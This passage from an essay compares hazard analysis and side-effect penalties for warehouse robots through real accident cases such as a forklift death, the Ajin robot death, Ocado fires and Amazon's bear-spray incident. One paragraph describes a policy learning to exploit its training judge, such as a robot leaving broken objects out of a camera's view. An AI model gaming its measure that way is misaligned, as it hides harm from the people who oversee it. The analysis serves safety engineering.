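A death at a water-bottling plant in December 2015 is more instructive. The plant's driverless forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when they sensed an obstacle, according to *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a preliminary account from the Washington State FACE Program, which investigates workplace deaths. Torn plastic wrap often set off the alarm. Investigators believe a 45-year-old dock coordinator bent or knelt under a forklift's raised forks to pull out a strip of wrap. He was probably outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed its task and the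 forks came down on him.

The manufacturer had foreseen the danger. Its manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, and signs on the vehicle warned them not to stand under the forks. But ISO 12100 ranks instructions and warnings as the weakest kind of control, and frequent alarms gave people a reason to take shortcuts. If the forklift had required a manual restart after every obstacle, it would have stayed still even if someone forgot the emergency stop. The investigators mainly recommended more training and spot checks, which rely on people remembering.

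An STPA team would examine the command to resume. The forklift was programmed to move again once its sensor field was clear, but someone could be under the forks and outside that field, so it could kill him even if every part worked as designed. A penalty based on the same sensors would also have missed him. Radio tags might have helped. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, which discusses accidents with newer types of robots, suggests them as one way to keep people at a safe distance from a machine.

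### Deaths during maintenance

In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker at Ajin's car-parts factory in Alabama, entered a robot enclosure to deal with a sensor fault. A machine started up, and a robotic arm struck and killed her. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, Ajin's written procedures called for cutting the power before anyone went in, but supervisors had not effectively enforced them for at least two years. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered enclosures without following the procedures at least five times in front of supervisors, and supervisors did the same on two other occasions.

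A better hazard list would not have saved her, because the danger had been public knowledge since at least 1984. OSHA's *Robotics* notes that a US government alert that year described a worker who entered a robot's range to do maintenance and was pinned against a steel pole. An STPA could have added the supervisors to the analysis, since they are controllers too. One unsafe control action would be "the supervisor does not stop someone from entering while the power is on". The analyst would then ask how senior managers would find out that this was happening. The court later ordered weekly inspections and an anonymous way to report safety concerns, both of which would give managers that information.

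Michigan State University's *Case 135* describes the death of a 46-year-old foreman who went into a robot's enclosure to clean sensors. The gate's key system was faulty, and one end of the enclosure had no barrier. When he handled a sensor connector, the arm pushed him into an open press. His coworkers needed a code to back the arm away by hand, and he was the only person on the shift who knew it. A conventional assessment should catch the missing barrier, but the reliance on one person for the code is easier to find with STPA, in which analysts consider what happens if nobody gives a necessary command.

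In December 2024, an 18-year-old entered a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as they should. A coworker who didn't know he was inside then reset the machine, which killed him, according to the safety blog SAFTENG. The reset needed some check that the enclosure was empty, such as a personal padlock that only the person inside could remove.

A penalty would have done little to prevent these accidents. The robots would have needed to detect that someone was inside, and an ordinary interlock could then have kept them still. All four workers who died, including the man under the forklift, were dealing with a sensor or with a stop that a sensor had triggered. Designers who add sensors to a robot should therefore consider how people will clean and repair them and clear false alarms.

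### The punctured can

In December 2018, an automated machine at Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a nine-ounce can of bear repellent. The spray spread through a confined area on the third floor (*OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical*, 2018). Workers had trouble breathing and felt burning in their throats and eyes (KCUR, 2018). Twenty-four people went to hospital, one in critical condition, and 30 others received treatment at the scene (Youn, 2018).

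USA Today's *Amazon warehouse NJ accident shines light on company's safety record* (2018) reported that the can fell off a shelf, while another account says a machine hit it. Both could be true if the machine hit the can after it fell.

A similar accident had happened three years earlier, in 2015, when a robot ran over a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in Haslet, Texas, according to public records cited in a Wired article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Another can ruptured in Indiana in 2018, and an employee there blamed packaging that popped open when someone picked it up, according to Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn't its first*. By December 2018, an assessor with access to the company's records could have listed this product as a hazard.

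Without those records, an assessor would probably have listed pressurised cans in general. They would have been less likely to expect one small can to affect 54 people, so they might have rated the risk too low to do much about it. STPA would help somewhat by prompting the team to ask when it is unsafe for a vehicle to keep moving, for example when stock has fallen in its path, but the team would still have to know what was in the can.

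A penalty is most promising in this case. A robot with a penalty for irreversible changes would have had a reason not to burst any can, whether it held bear repellent or shaving foam. Staying still would also have been a safe baseline. But the robot would have had to notice the can and predict that touching it in that way would break it. The penalty would also have had to outweigh what the robot would lose by going around.

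If the machine was a floor vehicle, a rule to stop for any object in its path would have been simpler and more reliable. A penalty has a clearer advantage for a robot with a gripper, which has to touch cans to do its job and so can't treat every contact as a fault.

### Two fires at Ocado

The British online grocer Ocado uses robots that run along the top of a large grid and pick groceries from the containers below. In February 2019, a fire destroyed its warehouse in Andover, which had more than 500 of these robots. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) traces the fire to electrical arcing while a robot was charging. The arcing set the robot's plastic lid alight, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*.

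The fire started at 1:41 a.m., but the automatic detection system missed it. An engineer noticed it at 2:15, and staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff later turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire began. Firefighters couldn't reach the burning part of the grid, which Ocado had not designed for people to enter, and they fought the fire for four days.

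An FMEA should include an electrical fault in a charger. STPA would add the human decisions, such as turning off the sprinklers too soon or calling for help too late. A penalty would have given the robot no reason to act differently. The robot was parked and charging, so the fire would also have happened in the inaction baseline, and the penalty for it would have been zero.

In July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith and started another fire. About 800 staff left the building and around 100 firefighters attended, according to the London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Nobody was hurt, and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). The company credited fire measures it had introduced after a safety review in 2019.

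That explanation serves Ocado's interests, but it is plausible. Once the company knew that a robot fire could destroy a building, it could limit the damage without predicting what would start the next fire. According to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure* (2022), Ocado also said that a newer series of robots would prevent fires with the same cause.

Ocado's statement doesn't explain why the robots collided. If the control software gave them conflicting routes, STPA might have found the problem, while FMEA would be the better method for a broken wheel or brake. A penalty would probably have added little. A collision stops a robot from finishing its task, so a robot that could predict one would already have a reason to avoid it.

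### A disputed case about pace

Strain injuries usually develop over weeks or months, so they rarely produce incident reports like the ones above. The closest equivalent is an inspection of Amazon's warehouse in Kent, Washington. Inspectors found that 10 of the 12 processes they evaluated created a serious hazard of back, shoulder, wrist and knee injuries, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). They blamed repetitive lifting, carrying and twisting at a fast pace, and the agency fined Amazon $60,000.

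Amazon appealed this and other citations. By Amazon's account in Insurance Journal (2024), a judge ruled in July 2024 that the state had too little evidence that the pace was hazardous. In October the appeals board upheld its decision to drop all four citations, as Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reported. The case therefore doesn't establish that Amazon's pace injured anyone, but it shows what an analysis of pace would have to cover.

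As at the packing bench, a standard risk assessment would list the strain, but only an STPA would limit the hourly target. A penalty on the robot would miss the problem almost entirely, because a packer's sore shoulder doesn't reduce what the robot can do. To respond, the robot would have to detect strain in people over several months and predict how its pace contributes.

### The verdicts, case by case

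| Case | Earlier warning | Would a standard assessment have listed the hazard? | Would STPA have added something? | Would a penalty have changed the robot's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand under a vehicle, Ohio | None reported | Yes; people foreseeably reach for switches | Little | No; it would have to detect the hand and value it |
| Ankle broken by a drive unit, Colorado | None reported | Yes; a moving vehicle near people | Little | No; a rule to stop would be simpler |
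| Worker under a forklift's forks, Washington | Manual and warning signs | Yes | Yes; the command to resume while someone is underneath | No; he was probably outside the sensors' range |
| Regina Elsea, Alabama | Written procedures | Yes | Yes; supervisors who let people in with the power on | No; it would have to know she was inside |
| Punctured can, New Jersey | Similar accident in Texas | Probably, but with too low a severity | A little; stock falling into a robot's path | Possibly, if it noticed the can and predicted the puncture |
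| Fire at Andover | None reported | Yes; an electrical fault in a charger | Yes; sprinklers turned off and a late call for help | No; the fire also happens if the robot does nothing |
| Fire at Erith | Fire at Andover | Yes | Possibly; conflicting routes | Probably not; a collision already costs the robot its task |
| Pace of work, Kent | OSHA's 2015 warning to Amazon | Partly; strain, but not the quota | Yes, if the analysis includes managers | No; strain doesn't limit the robot |

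According to the UNC School of Law, the 2015 warning was about ergonomic risk factors at Amazon. It is therefore weaker evidence about Kent than the forklift's manual is about the forklift.

Standards do best on contact and maintenance hazards, at least at listing them. Whether they would have prevented an accident depends on the control used for the hazard. The worker under the forks and Elsea both died from listed hazards whose controls relied on people following a procedure. A physical control that worked without anyone's cooperation would have been more likely to save them.

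The expectation that penalties help with unlisted damage to objects is based on a single case, and even in that case the vehicle version has a simpler solution. But these accidents are a biased sample for judging penalties, because public records rarely include accidents that damage only objects. The selection also understates how important ordinary contact hazards are. Of 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024 in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot", 18 appear to involve someone being struck, caught or crushed.

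The pattern for pace needs a small correction, since a standard assessment does list strain.

### What each approach needs and how it fails

| | Hazard analysis | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Tasks, objects, people and limits of use, supplied by a team that knows the work | A baseline, a measure of change, a penalty strength and a model that predicts effects |
| Evidence for an inspector | A hazard table, stopping distances, measured forces and reliability ratings | Test results showing fewer side effects in the situations tested |
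| Typical failure | A missing hazard, or a control that people bypass | A change the robot can't detect or predict, or one that the measure barely counts |
| Default safe behaviour | Stop | Do nothing |
| Repair after an accident | Add the hazard and a control | Change the measure or its strength, then retest the policy |

An inspector can do much more with a hazard analysis. In the Michigan case, inspectors could cite the employer for unguarded access, missing written procedures and a lack of training, which they could check without predicting what the robot would do next. According to the UNC School of Law, OSHA reportedly thinks an employer who meets the American standard for industrial robots shouldn't have any problems.

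Enforcement is much harder when no standard sets a limit. OSHA cited warehouse and delivery employers for more than 2,500 violations from 2018 to 2023, but only 11 involved ergonomic hazards, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2024). OSHA has no ergonomic standard, so it has to cite employers under a general duty, which requires a high level of evidence. Inspectors would have a similar problem with a side-effect penalty, since no standard specifies an acceptable baseline or value of *λ*.

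The inspector would also need an independent way to measure side effects. Gao and colleagues warn against evaluating a finished policy with the same learned judge that rewarded it during training, because the policy may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A robot trained to minimise a camera-based damage score might learn to leave broken objects out of the camera's view.

Reviewers can sometimes spot a missing hazard by reading the table. A badly chosen penalty is harder to spot because the robot may behave well for months before it encounters an object it can destroy with little penalty.

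Both approaches depend on a default behaviour, and the accidents show how either default can fail. The forklift had stopped with its forks raised, but it was ready to move again. In Michigan, the press was on hold while the robot next to it was still in automatic mode. At Andover, the robot that started the fire was only charging. Engineers therefore have to specify what "stopped" or "inactive" means for each part of the machine, including its power, its load and the conditions for restarting.

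### Hard limits with a penalty inside them

An engineer could combine the two approaches. The hazard analysis would set limits that the policy can't exceed for any amount of task reward, such as a minimum distance from people or a ban on releasing an uncovered blade. A penalty would then help the robot choose among the plans that obey those limits. In symbols, the robot picks the plan *p* in the permitted set *A* that maximises:

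*r*(*p*) − *λ* · *d*(*p*)

As before, *r* is the task reward, *d* measures unneeded change and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, here set to 6. Suppose the packing robot has to move the parcel, and someone has left an open tub of glue on the bench. The glue isn't in the hazard table, and spilling it would rule out half of the other tasks that the penalty considers. The robot has three possible plans.

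| Plan | Task reward | Obeys the limits | Share of other tasks lost | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing fast past the packer | 12 | No | 0 | 12 |
| Take the short route and spill the glue | 10 | Yes | 1/2 | 7 |
| Take the long route | 8 | Yes | 0 | 8 |

With only the penalty, the robot would swing past the packer, since a near miss doesn't affect its other tasks. With only the limits, it would spill the glue, and with both, it would take the long route.

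The limits have to stay separate from the reward. If coming too close to the packer only reduced the reward, a valuable enough task could make up for it.

The robot also needs a fallback, like the routine for putting down the hot pan, for when no plan is acceptable. Gao and colleagues add that a robot carrying a mug would have to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable before continuing, and that it might still need help. If engineers used the same routine as the response to a stop and as the penalty's baseline, they would have only one default behaviour to validate.

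The strongest argument for the combination is that the hazard analysis doesn't have to rely on the penalty. The assessor can require the risk to people to be acceptable with the penalty turned off. If the penalty then fails to account for the glue, the robot still keeps its distance from the packer. The penalty would mainly reduce spills and breakages, and occasionally prevent an injury from a hazard nobody listed. Damaged goods already cost warehouses money, so they might adopt the penalty even if no regulator gave them credit for it.

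A broad rule such as "Don't spill open containers" would also cover the glue, and an inspector could understand it more easily than a value of *λ*, which is a good reason to write the rule first. But a rule like that works poorly when some change is unavoidable, as when the robot has to choose between denting a box and scratching a table. A penalty lets the robot compare the two, if the measure reflects how much people care about each.

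The two parts could also fail together. If the limits and the penalty both rely on the same delayed camera image, the robot may misjudge where the packer is and what it is about to knock over. Gao and colleagues warn that a single out-of-date estimate can undermine several safeguards. The distance limit should therefore use its own rated sensors, while the penalty can use the less reliable camera. A shared fallback creates a similar dependence, so it needs especially thorough testing.

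A more serious concern is that a penalty meant to protect objects could endanger people by making the robot stop too often. Suppose the robot stops three times an hour and someone has to come and fix the problem each time. Over 2,000 hours a year, that is 6,000 visits. If people skip the emergency stop on one visit in 100, then 60 times a year someone will approach a robot that could restart. The forklift's frequent false alarms exposed people to this kind of danger.

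Designers can reduce this danger by letting people answer the robot from a distance. A robot using the KnowNo method scores its possible actions and asks for help when more than one remains plausible. The packer could reply on a screen without reaching into the robot's workspace. However, KnowNo's statistical guarantee covers only tasks similar to those used to calibrate it, so it may not cover tasks involving unfamiliar objects. Any stop that requires someone to approach the robot should also require a manual restart, since the worker under the forks died when his forklift restarted by itself.

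If managers keep raising a warehouse's hourly target, neither the limits nor the penalty would slow the work down. The employer would still need the limit on the scheduling software that came from the packing bench's STPA.
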